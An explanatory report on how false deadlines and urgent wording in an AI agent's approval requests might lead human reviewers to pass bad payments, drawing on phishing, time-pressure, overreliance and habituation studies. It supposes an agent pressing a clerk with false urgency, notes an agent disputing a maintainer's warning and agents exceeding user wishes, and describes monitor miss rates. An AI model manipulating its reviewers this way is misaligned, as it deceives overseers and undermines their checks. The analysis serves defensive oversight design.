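With 62,000 recipients, Williams and colleagues could measure the response to each email very precisely, but their comparison of cues rests on only nine emails. Suppose four of the nine had invoked an authority and two of those had been about pay. Interest in pay would then look like obedience to authority, and doubling the number of employees would not help. Using more emails would help, and it is feasible. *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training* (2022) used 144 emails with more than 31,000 participants.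 Even the hospital study had only twelve emails, so its estimate for each cue compares six emails with the other six. Twelve emails are also too few to show whether urgency works better on one topic than another.

Authority also took different forms across the studies. At PNNL it was a legal department, and at the hospital it was an address and some contact details. Neither is quite the same as a message saying that the recipient's own finance director has agreed to a payment.

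Workplaces may also differ from campuses, because a manager can discipline an employee, while a student may have little to fear from ignoring an administrator. This could explain why authority helped the senders in the large workplace study but not at the university, though the two studies also used different emails, which could explain the difference too. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which analyses simulations at 36 organisations, notes that most earlier large-scale studies covered only one or two. Results can vary a lot even within one organisation, as they did between the hospital's medical and nursing staff.

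Studies also disagree about personalised wording. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution and found that personalised phrasing drew more clicks. At the hospital, greeting people by name had no reliable effect overall, though it raised the response among nurses and similar staff.

Finally, the same cue can persuade some readers and make others suspicious. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* split almost evenly on whether urgency counted for or against a message. If employees differ in the same way, an average effect near zero could hide some who rush and others who become more careful. There is a hint of this in the hospital's results, where urgent wording raised the response slightly and alarm words in capitals, if anything, lowered it. A plain statement that payment is due today may therefore be more dangerous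 than a red banner, although the alarm-word effect is small enough to be chance.

The hospital's estimate for urgency deserves the most weight because it comes from a randomised comparison that balanced the topics. The studies disagree on whether authoritative wording helps or hurts the sender, so a firm shouldn't assume that a director's name will sway its reviewers or that they will resist it.

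### Whether training helps

Embedded training, the usual response to phishing, consists of simulated phishing emails followed by immediate training for those who fail the test (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). De Bona and Paci found that employees thought the training worked but that it did not make them less susceptible.

Larger studies of training are no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis randomly assigned employees to lecture videos with a quiz, to the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or to no training before the test. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or how many reported the email. The untrained group was small, because the firm had to train most of its staff for compliance reasons, so the comparison with no training is less precise than one would expect from a study of 12,511 employees. But the result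 agrees with earlier work. According to Rozema and Davis, two company studies from ETH Zurich, the second by Lain and colleagues, found no improvement in security across more than 19,000 employees. They also cite a 2025 study of more than 19,500 healthcare employees as evidence that training does little.

Older studies of training had more encouraging results. In the meta-analysis, trained people fell for phishing 0.4 times as often as untrained people, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3, which includes both a 90% reduction and a 30% increase.

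These results are hard to interpret partly because embedded training goes only to people who click, and those people may have been more likely to click all along. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using records of 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 campaigns at a US research university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not.

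Hydari and colleagues reweight the records to balance people's earlier clicking and reporting. They also allow for lasting differences between people, partly by accounting for whether each person clicked on the first email they received.

| Adjustment | Increase in the chance of clicking on the next email after a click |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
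| Both | 7.1 points |

They treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the plausible lower and upper limits, because the combined method may not remove every lasting difference between people. From the lower limit, they calculate that roughly 85–90% of apparent repeat clicking may reflect these differences rather than the effect of the previous click. That conclusion depends heavily on the lower limit. The upper limit, which is also their main estimate, is only about 39% below the unadjusted figure. Lasting differences clearly matter, but whether they account for most repeat clicking is less certain than the 85–90% figure suggests.

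At either limit, people who clicked and saw the lesson were more likely to click next time than comparable people who had not clicked. This doesn't prove that the lesson did harm, because everyone who clicked was sent to it, leaving no one who clicked without a lesson to compare them with.

The repeat effect rose from 4.1 points when two successive emails had no cues in common to 11.1 points when their cues were identical. Urgency strengthened the effect and authority weakened it. Some lessons seemed to work better than others, and the effect almost disappeared for those that focused on emotions or mental shortcuts and also prompted people to report suspicious mail. But each lesson came with its own email, so the lesson's design may not explain the difference.

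This suggests looking for the reviewers at a checkpoint who repeatedly approve bad urgent requests. If the differences between people last, another training course for the whole accounts department will do little for those few, and the firm may do better to give them a stronger safeguard or other work.

Specific warnings have a better record than training. In a second experiment at the hospital, in May 2024, 16.5% of staff who got an ordinary phishing email tried to log in. Banners that explicitly warned of phishing cut that share by 80% to 94%, whereas a general "EXTERNAL" label in the subject line had no reliable effect. Tolsdorf and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit because the banners appeared only on phishing emails, so the experiment did not measure what happens when a filter also flags genuine mail. The nearest equivalent for the clerk would be a warning that this supplier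 has never used this account, which would appear only if the software detects the change.

### From a phishing email to an approval request

The argument for applying this evidence to AI approvals is roughly that urgent wording makes employees more likely to do what a phishing email asks, so a false deadline in an approval request, which puts similar words in front of similar employees, will lead them to approve more bad requests.

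The size of the first effect makes a large difference to how many bad requests get approved. Suppose a clerk approves 20 of 100 bad requests when the wording is calm. If urgency multiplied those approvals by 1.1, as at the hospital, the clerk would approve about 22. With the meta-analysis's multiplier of 2.6, the clerk would approve 52. The lower figure has better evidence behind it, but a checkpoint differs from an inbox in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

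The clerk expects the finance agent to ask about invoices, whereas a phishing email arrives uninvited and its recipient can wonder why anyone is writing. This probably makes a false deadline more effective when it comes from the agent. The hard emails at the financial technology firm also resembled normal work, and they drew twice as many clicks as the easy ones. Using an internal address at the hospital had almost no effect, which is a reason for some doubt, but an address is easier to overlook than a firm's own approval screen.

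Reviewers who assigned the task themselves can also be better protected. Someone who asked an agent to pay March's invoices may notice that it is now asking to pay into a new account. That protection is weaker when another department assigned the task and the reviewer sees only the final request.

Many people who don't click on a phishing email may not have dealt with it at all. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, only about 40% of recipients clicked the link in a genuine email. An approval request holds up the payment until someone responds, so more people will read the false deadline. More people will also see the unfamiliar account number, so urgent wording could have a larger or smaller effect in approval requests than in phishing emails.

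**Approving a request commits a person to more than clicking a link does.** People can click out of curiosity and still stop before any damage occurs, though the share who stop varies. At the hospital, 85% of those who clicked went on to try to log in, though nobody checked whether the passwords were real. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of recipients clicked, and about 3% submitted credentials in the campaigns that asked for them. A clerk who approves a $48,000 payment knows that money will leave the firm and may have to explain the decision later. Urgent wording should therefore be less effective there than in an email, provided the clerk treats the approval as a decision rather than a routine click.

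The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether higher stakes make people more careful. Riskier requests drew 0.9 times the response of less risky ones, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.5.

**Bad approval requests may be rarer than test phishing emails.** The difference is smaller than it first appears, because although researchers send only fake emails, each employee receives them among a lot of genuine mail. Rozema and Davis sent just one per person. If bad approval requests are rarer still, reviewers will have even less reason to expect one and will be less suspicious of a false deadline.

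The rarity of bad requests also limits how often the wording can do damage. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 78% lets through one more bad request per 5,000 requests. A fall from 80% to 48% lets through 16 more. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

**A deadline at a checkpoint can leave little time for checking.** People can still answer an email marked "immediately" the next day, and at the hospital, responses to the fake emails peaked again on the next working day. But a clerk who believes at 4:30 that a payment must leave by 5 has only half an hour to reach the supplier. The wording is likely to have a larger effect here than in a phishing experiment, because the clerk has less time as well as more worry. Laboratory phishing studies that impose time limits are better evidence for this situation.

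Unlike the single simulated phishing emails in these experiments, an agent can respond to a person's objections. The agent in the UK AISI incident disputed a maintainer's warning, and a finance agent could likewise answer a clerk's doubts with new reasons to hurry. Such persistence would probably increase the effect of urgent and authoritative wording, but these experiments don't measure it.

**The clerk may be the only person who sees the request.** Attackers often send the same phishing email to many employees, so one alert recipient can protect the rest. Rozema and Davis grouped their results by email and type of training, and in 36% to 55% of those groups somebody reported the email before anyone else clicked. Once PNNL's security staff confirm a real phishing email, PNNL deletes every copy. When a payment request goes to only one clerk, no other recipient can report it first, so the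 same rate of individual mistakes would do more harm.

Sommestad and Karlzén found that very few phishing experiments measured how people respond to genuine email, and adjusting for these differences cannot fill that gap. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the hospital's extra 2.9 points came from people being worse at telling phishing from genuine email or being more willing to act on any message.

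## Judging what less time does to a decision

In a laboratory, researchers can mix genuine emails with phishing ones to measure discrimination and leaning separately, which few field experiments can do. They can also set how long people have to decide. People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A simple model of this trade-off helps explain why the same time pressure can harm one reviewer's decisions far more than another's.

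### How evidence builds up to a decision

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two answers, here approving or refusing a request. As the clerk looks at the request, each detail moves a running total up towards approval or down towards refusal. The clerk approves when the total reaches +a and refuses when it reaches −a. Single details can mislead, so the total fluctuates, but on average it moves towards the right answer at a rate v, called the drift. Clear evidence produces a high drift. A cautious clerk sets the two thresholds far apart, with a large a.

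If the total starts at zero and the random part of its movement has a standard size of 1, the model gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

With v = 1 and a = 1, the clerk is right 88% of the time and takes an average of 0.76 arbitrary units of time. If the clerk hurries by lowering a to 0.5, accuracy falls to 73% and the average time falls to 0.23. Hurrying cuts the average time by about 70% and more than doubles the error rate.

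Poor evidence also lowers accuracy, but without saving any time. If v drops to 0.5 while a stays at 1, accuracy is again 73%, but the average decision takes 0.92 units. To get back to 88%, the clerk would have to double a to 2 and spend about 3 units, four times as long as with clear evidence.

These formulas assume that the clerk starts out neutral. A clerk who has approved forty-nine harmless requests that day may start partway towards approval. With a head start of s, the chance of approval is

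[1 − exp(−2v(a + s))] / [1 − exp(−4av)]

where v is positive for sound requests and negative for bad ones. The table uses a drift of 1 for sound requests and −1 for bad ones.

| Clerk | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (a = 1), neutral start | 88% | 12% |
| Hurried (a = 0.5), neutral start | 73% | 27% |
| Unhurried, head start of 0.25 | 79% | 6% |
| Hurried, head start of 0.25 | 46% | 10% |

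Hurrying lowers the neutral clerk's catch rate by 15 points and lowers the rate of the clerk with a head start by more than 30. The second clerk's d' falls from about 2.3 to 1.2, and c rises from 0.35 to 0.69. To an experimenter, this clerk would appear to discriminate less well and lean further towards approval, even though only the clerk's caution has changed, not the head start.

The model fits a clerk's work only roughly, because it assumes that evidence comes in gradually from the screen. The clerk's best evidence is the supplier's record or a phone call, which arrives all at once and only if the clerk looks for it. A well-made fraudulent request may even shift the total evidence towards approval the longer the clerk looks at it. In that case, extra time helps only if the clerk uses it to get new evidence.

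### Judging emails against the clock

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to rate 36 emails, half of them phishing. They told some participants they had only five minutes for the whole task and told the others to work at their own pace, which took roughly 10 to 15 minutes. The hurried group was worse at telling the phishing emails from the rest, with an average d' of 1.00 against 1.19.

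For someone with no bias toward either answer, those values correspond to catching about 69 of every 100 phishing emails when hurried and 72 when unhurried. That is a small loss for cutting the time by at least half. If the hurried group took five minutes and the unhurried group took twelve and a half, the drift-diffusion model would predict a fall from 72 to about 64. Some of the unhurried group's time was probably spent on things that added no evidence, such as moving between emails.

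Two other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) had two groups of 191 people sort genuine and phishing emails under high or low time pressure. People told the two kinds apart better under low time pressure, while their tendency to favor one answer depended on how many phishing features an email contained. In a student thesis, *The Individual Differences in Cue Utilisation, Decision Making, and Time Pressure*, Valenzuela (2021) gave 200 students 50 genuine and 10 phishing emails, with either 7 or 15 seconds for each. The students with more time were better at detecting phishing.

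The evidence suggests that less time mainly makes people worse at telling bad emails from sound ones. It is less clear whether it also changes how inclined they are to judge an email bad, since Jones and colleagues don't report this separately for the hurried and unhurried groups. If that inclination stays the same, giving reviewers more time should raise the catch rate and reduce false refusals. Extra time would then be easier to justify to a finance department, because having fewer held-up payments would offset some of the cost.

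### Following an AI's proposal in a hurry

Nobody in those experiments suggested an answer to the participants. At a checkpoint, the agent has already filled in the payment form, and a clerk who is short of time can simply accept it.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied this with logic puzzles in which people used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

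In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some had two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The table shows the results without timers and then with them. "Followed poor advice" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants matched, and the accuracy score gives half credit for a second-best answer.

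| When the AI's advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| After the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Never | 86 → 44 | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |

The timers clearly increased overreliance when the advice came with the puzzle. The increase was smaller, and only marginally significant, when people answered before seeing the advice. A typical approval prompt resembles the riskier arrangement, because the clerk sees the agent's proposal before forming any view of the payment.

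Accuracy hardly fell among people who had the AI's help, even though those who saw its advice first followed far more of its mistakes. The AI was right more often than not, so copying it was a fairly good way to save time. The pattern would be stronger with a finance agent whose requests are nearly all sound. Hurried clerks would look accurate overall but miss more of the few bad requests that the checkpoint exists to stop.

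An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant effect of the timers on overreliance. Those participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and after working with a timer they stayed quick when it was removed. Practice may explain some of that speed. But if the habit of rushing persists, a run of urgent requests could also weaken the clerk's review of the non-urgent ones that follow.

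In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an initial answer, saw the verdict of an AI that was right half the time, and then gave a final answer. In the timed part, people earned the 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They averaged about 30 seconds per review without a limit and about 20 with one, so they hurried more than the limit required.

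When the verdict came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made people worse on average at both accepting correct verdicts and resisting wrong ones. This suggests that they got worse at telling good advice from bad, since only leaning more towards the AI would have made them accept more of its correct verdicts. One participant did describe leaning towards the AI in the timed cases: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went ..." Without any explanation, the limit mainly weakened people's resistance to wrong verdicts, which could mean that they leaned more towards the AI. The version with explanations is closer to an approval request, since an AI model usually writes the reasons that the clerk reads.

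In that study, people who stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer spent 40% longer on their first judgement, with almost no change in accuracy. Unaided people get only about 55% of these reviews right, barely better than guessing. Under the drift-diffusion model, going from 55% to 60% would take about four times as long. A clerk whose screen shows almost no useful evidence is in much the same position.

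Time pressure affects experts too, though the best-known figures are easy to misread. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance on the AI was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

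Those figures measure how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, not how often they agreed with it. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI suggests 60%. A reliance of 0.49 gives a final answer of 49.8%, and a reliance of 0.55 gives 51%. The difference is statistically significant but small. Some of it may not be reliance, because the measure includes any change from the first estimate, and people are likely to revise a rushed estimate more on a second look.

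In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) appear to analyse the same experiment, but they look at how often people who were right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. This happened about 7% of the time. The countdown didn't make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger. As in the alien puzzles, the countdown harmed overall performance less when participants had the AI's help. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

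Time pressure can make people rely on automation more or less, according to earlier research cited in the 2026 pathology paper. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely less on the advice. People who don't have time to weigh advice may keep their first answer. The clerk usually has no earlier answer to keep, so a hurried clerk is more likely to fall back on the agent's proposal.

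### When the deadline is only a claim

A false deadline takes no time away from the clerk. If nothing happens at 5 pm, the clerk can ring the supplier at 4:50 or the next morning. The claim can have the effect of a real limit only if the clerk believes it, or at least acts as though it were true, and feels too short of time for a proper review. It lets a problem through only if the clerk then cuts the review short, instead of refusing or asking a colleague, and skips the part that would have exposed the problem.

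The experiments on time pressure resemble a claimed deadline more than they first appear to, because participants could continue after several of the time limits had passed.

| Study | Limit | What happened to people who went over it |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds recommended per puzzle | The timer turned red and kept counting |
| Jones and colleagues | Five minutes for 36 emails | The paper describes no penalty |
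| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds per review | They lost the chance of a 50-cent bonus |
| Rosbach and colleagues (2024) | Ten seconds per image | The image had already blurred, but late answers counted |

The alien puzzles are the most useful of these for judging false deadlines. Everyone had the same 20 minutes and nothing forced them to finish a puzzle in 60 seconds, but those who could see the timers still worked much faster and followed more bad advice. DeDonno's card-choosing experiment, which varied what people heard about the time available, supports the same conclusion.

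The hotel reviews suggest that a deadline doesn't have to be tight to make people hurry. At 4:30, a clerk with a 5 pm deadline has half an hour for a comparison that takes four minutes, but might still rush it if they reacted like those participants.

It is harder to infer from these experiments whether a clerk at a checkpoint would believe a deadline. The participants had no reason to doubt the researchers who set the timers, but the clerk's deadline comes in the request the clerk is supposed to question, and urgent wording can itself look suspicious.

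In *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion*, Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues tested urgent wording but reported no time limit for judging each email. Their 353 students judged 24 emails, half of them phishing. Half the emails demanded a response within 48 hours or less, and the rest mentioned no time frame. Urgency made no reliable difference to how often students recognised phishing, but it made them more suspicious of legitimate emails. At a checkpoint, the same effect would mean that reviewers caught about as many bad requests but refused more legitimate ones, so they would be worse at telling the two apart.

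That result has some weaknesses. The urgent and calm messages were different emails, so something other than urgency could explain the difference, and the legitimate emails included only six of each. The students were also playing a fictional person and had nothing at stake themselves. And because the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 20 minutes as probably careless, they may have removed some of the people most inclined to rush.

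Shoppers don't reliably respond to deadlines either. Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will* describes an experiment in which researchers offered free chocolate beside a countdown clock and kept shortening the time limit. The countdown seemed to attract people at first, but interest fell once the limit reached 30 minutes. "People thought this was some kind of rip-off," said Mukherjee, one of the researchers. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023) does not conclude that adding a deadline to an online offer consistently improves its results. It also suggests that giving an outside reason for the deadline may help more when little time remains. If reviewers react similarly, they may find "the bank's cut-off is 5 pm" easier to believe than a bare "by 5 pm". The bank's cut-off is also easier to check, since the firm knows what it is.

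A false deadline can also change what the clerk does first. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) reports five experiments in which people became more likely to choose a lower-paying task over a better-paying one when the lower-paying task merely seemed about to expire. The effect remained after the experiments controlled for sensible reasons to do the urgent task first, such as it being easier or its reward being more certain. At a checkpoint, the clerk would handle the payment with the false deadline first and could easily put off the call to the supplier, which has no deadline.

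Zhu's experiments are about which task people choose, though, not how well they do it. The clerk could even be more likely to catch a bad request if it comes first in the queue, when they may be fresher than at the end of the shift. The danger comes when the clerk treats approving the payment and checking the account as separate tasks and does only the urgent one.

That possibility shows the biggest difference between the experiments and the clerk's job. Participants judged the emails, puzzles, reviews and images mainly from what was on the screen, so hurrying meant reading or thinking less. The clerk can skip an outside check altogether, and skipping the phone call probably does more harm than reading the form quickly. If the clerk believes a false deadline, it could therefore do more damage at a checkpoint than a real time limit did in the laboratory.

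A direct test would vary the claimed deadline and the actual time separately, and it would include sound requests as well as bad ones. Some phishing research combines time pressure with features of the message. *Why people keep falling for phishing scams* (Butavicius, Taib and Han, 2022) examines time pressure alongside deception cues, and *Persuasion under pressure* (Auton and Sturman, 2025) examines time constraints alongside persuasion principles. Both papers concern emails, so neither would show how people respond to a deadline claimed by their own firm's AI agent.

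A false deadline will probably make some reviewers hurry, and those who do will probably be worse at telling requests they should approve from those they should reject. The average effect depends on how many hurry. If hurrying cuts a reviewer's catch rate from 88% to 73%, as in the neutral example, but only one reviewer in three hurries, the average catch rate would fall to 83%. It might not fall at all if some of the others became more suspicious, which would fit the small effect of urgent wording in the hospital's phishing test.

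A firm can check its records for signs of hurry by comparing how long reviewers spend on similar requests with and without a stated deadline. Faster approvals could mean either that reviewers were less cautious or that the wording persuaded them. Refusal times help distinguish the two, because in the drift-diffusion model a reviewer who has become less cautious also refuses faster, while one who starts closer to approval takes longer to refuse.

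## Judging what repeated approval does to attention

Anthropic used its coding agent, Claude Code, to measure how often people catch a bad request in a long run of harmless ones, and published the results in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt would not run the dangerous command.

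Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model judges the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The overlap between the testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
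| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed whatever auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming they behaved the same way with fewer prompts to answer.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline explains little of the overall failure. If all testers had refused at the early rate, the overall refusal rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Most of the early testers approved the command too. They may have brought the habit from other software, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

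The decline could have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose where the command appeared. People who click quickly may get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has also watched the agent work for a while and may have some reason to trust it.

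Anthropic also doesn't report how many sound prompts the testers refused. If the early testers refused 3% of them, the same share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject, their d' would be 0.93. If the late testers also refused 3%, their d' would be 0.24, meaning they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. But if the late testers refused only 0.5%, their d' would still be 0.93, and they would just have been more inclined to approve.

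The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people doing real work might be more careful. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

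The automated check did a little worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

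The most important limit for the clerk is that Anthropic mentions no deadline or other urgency cue in the dangerous prompt. The 13.6% is therefore a rate for calm requests, and it doesn't show how much further a false deadline would lower that rate.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. So these users do not approve everything an agent puts in front of them.

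The 39% may include safe plans that people rejected because they would rather do the work another way, so it is not a catch rate. Unwanted plans are probably also much more common than dangerous commands. The comparison is more useful as a clue about which decisions people engage with.

A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. To judge a command, they have to predict its effect, which may not be clear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Plans also arrive less often than commands, so the usage figures cannot separate the effect of readable wording from that of having fewer decisions to make.

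An experiment with everyday tasks suggests that people do much better when they can see the consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. In one group, 34 people decided whether to approve each of the assistant's 18 actions, which were described in plain language with the recipient or amount. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table compares this group with Anthropic's testers and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

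| Study | What people reviewed | Bad requests | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Agents' proposals | Half | 45% | 8% |
| Yan | Plain descriptions of everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% |

Yan's participants paid attention to what each action would do. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport, which few people would mind. Besides plain language, they had two other advantages. Bad requests were common enough to keep them alert, and the whole task took less than two and a half minutes, hardly long enough to tire them.

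Cutting the number of prompts did not help by itself. In a second group, an automated check let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts. A longer session might give a different result, since there would be more fatigue to prevent.

People who check one kind of work carefully can still approve another without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, an accounts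 clerk might examine every line of an invoice and then approve a change to the supplier's bank details without checking it.

### Habituation, tiredness and a reasonable bet

People use "approval fatigue" for several processes that have different remedies. Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. It happens without any decision, and often without the person noticing. Tiredness reduces attention to everything, including unfamiliar kinds of requests. A person can also reasonably decide that a request is so likely to be sound that reading it isn't worth the time.

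| Process | What gets less attention | What restores attention |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Requests that resemble earlier ones | A request that looks different and, in part, a night away |
| Tiredness | Every request | Rest |
| A reasonable bet | Requests that seem unlikely to cause much loss | Higher stakes or more bad requests |

Whether skipping the check is a reasonable bet depends on the size of the payment. Suppose 1 in 100 payment requests is fraudulent, and a four-minute check costs the firm $3 and catches 80% of the frauds. Checking a $48,000 payment would save the firm $384 on average, far more than the check costs. Checking a $50 payment would save only 40 cents, so the firm would be better off skipping the check. The clerk may weigh this differently, since checking takes the clerk's time and the firm bears any loss.

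The clearest evidence that habituation is separate from tiredness comes from brain scans. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 15 people saw a set of computer security warnings four times a day for five days, along with 20 new images of ordinary software each day. Tired people would respond less to the new images too, so the comparison isolates the effect of repetition. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of points people looked at on the screen also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over the week.

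The people in the scanner had nothing at risk, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. Among students who always saw the same warning design, refusals of risky apps fell from 87% to 55%. Among students who saw a warning whose appearance kept changing, refusals fell only to 76%.

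Some students may have knowingly accepted the risk, since refusing an app meant finding another one and nothing bad happened to those who broke the rule. That was true for both groups, but refusals fell by 32 points in the group whose warning looked the same each time and by 11 in the group whose warning varied. Roughly two-thirds of the larger fall therefore seems to have depended on the warning's unchanging appearance, as one would expect from habituation. At the end, the students still rated the risky permissions as very concerning.

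They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. A firm that sends its clerk only a few payments to approve each day can't assume the clerk will keep reading them.

In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's testers, who also saw one altered message in a familiar box, did about as well, but the tasks differed enough that the close match is probably a coincidence.

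Habituation and betting may not be entirely separate in the brain. The response may weaken because nerve cells respond less after recent activity, or because the brain estimates how likely something is to appear and responds less to what it expects. Vance and colleagues cite research suggesting that both contribute. If so, a clerk could bet that the next request is sound without deciding to, and honestly believe they had read it.

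### How quickly judges approve warrants

Legal training and a constitutional duty to check do not guarantee a slow review. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 search warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and more than 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten applications within a minute.

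The review times are more worrying than the high approval rate, which could just mean that police submit strong applications because they expect a judge to check. After allowing for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of them carefully or in full. The researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and found cases in which the review had clearly failed. The Utah courts told KSL NewsRadio that the article contains inaccuracies and that its methods have problems.

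The electronic system may not be why the judges were quick. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds. Repetition could explain the speed, but so could a heavy workload or trust in the police. The figures above don't show whether individual judges became quicker as they approved more warrants.

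The judges' position is still closer to the clerk's than to that of someone dismissing a pop-up. The judges and the clerk all receive requests from a familiar source that is usually right, can cause serious harm by approving a bad one, and are supposed to be the independent check.

### What users say and what goes wrong

Software practitioners rate their own attention more highly than Anthropic's results would suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "So after that, I stopped caring," said one interviewee, describing a run of similar requests.

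People may overstate how carefully they read, particularly if they become habituated without noticing. They may also read selectively. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra powers. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works if people read enough of each request to notice the risk. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a quick glance may not be enough.

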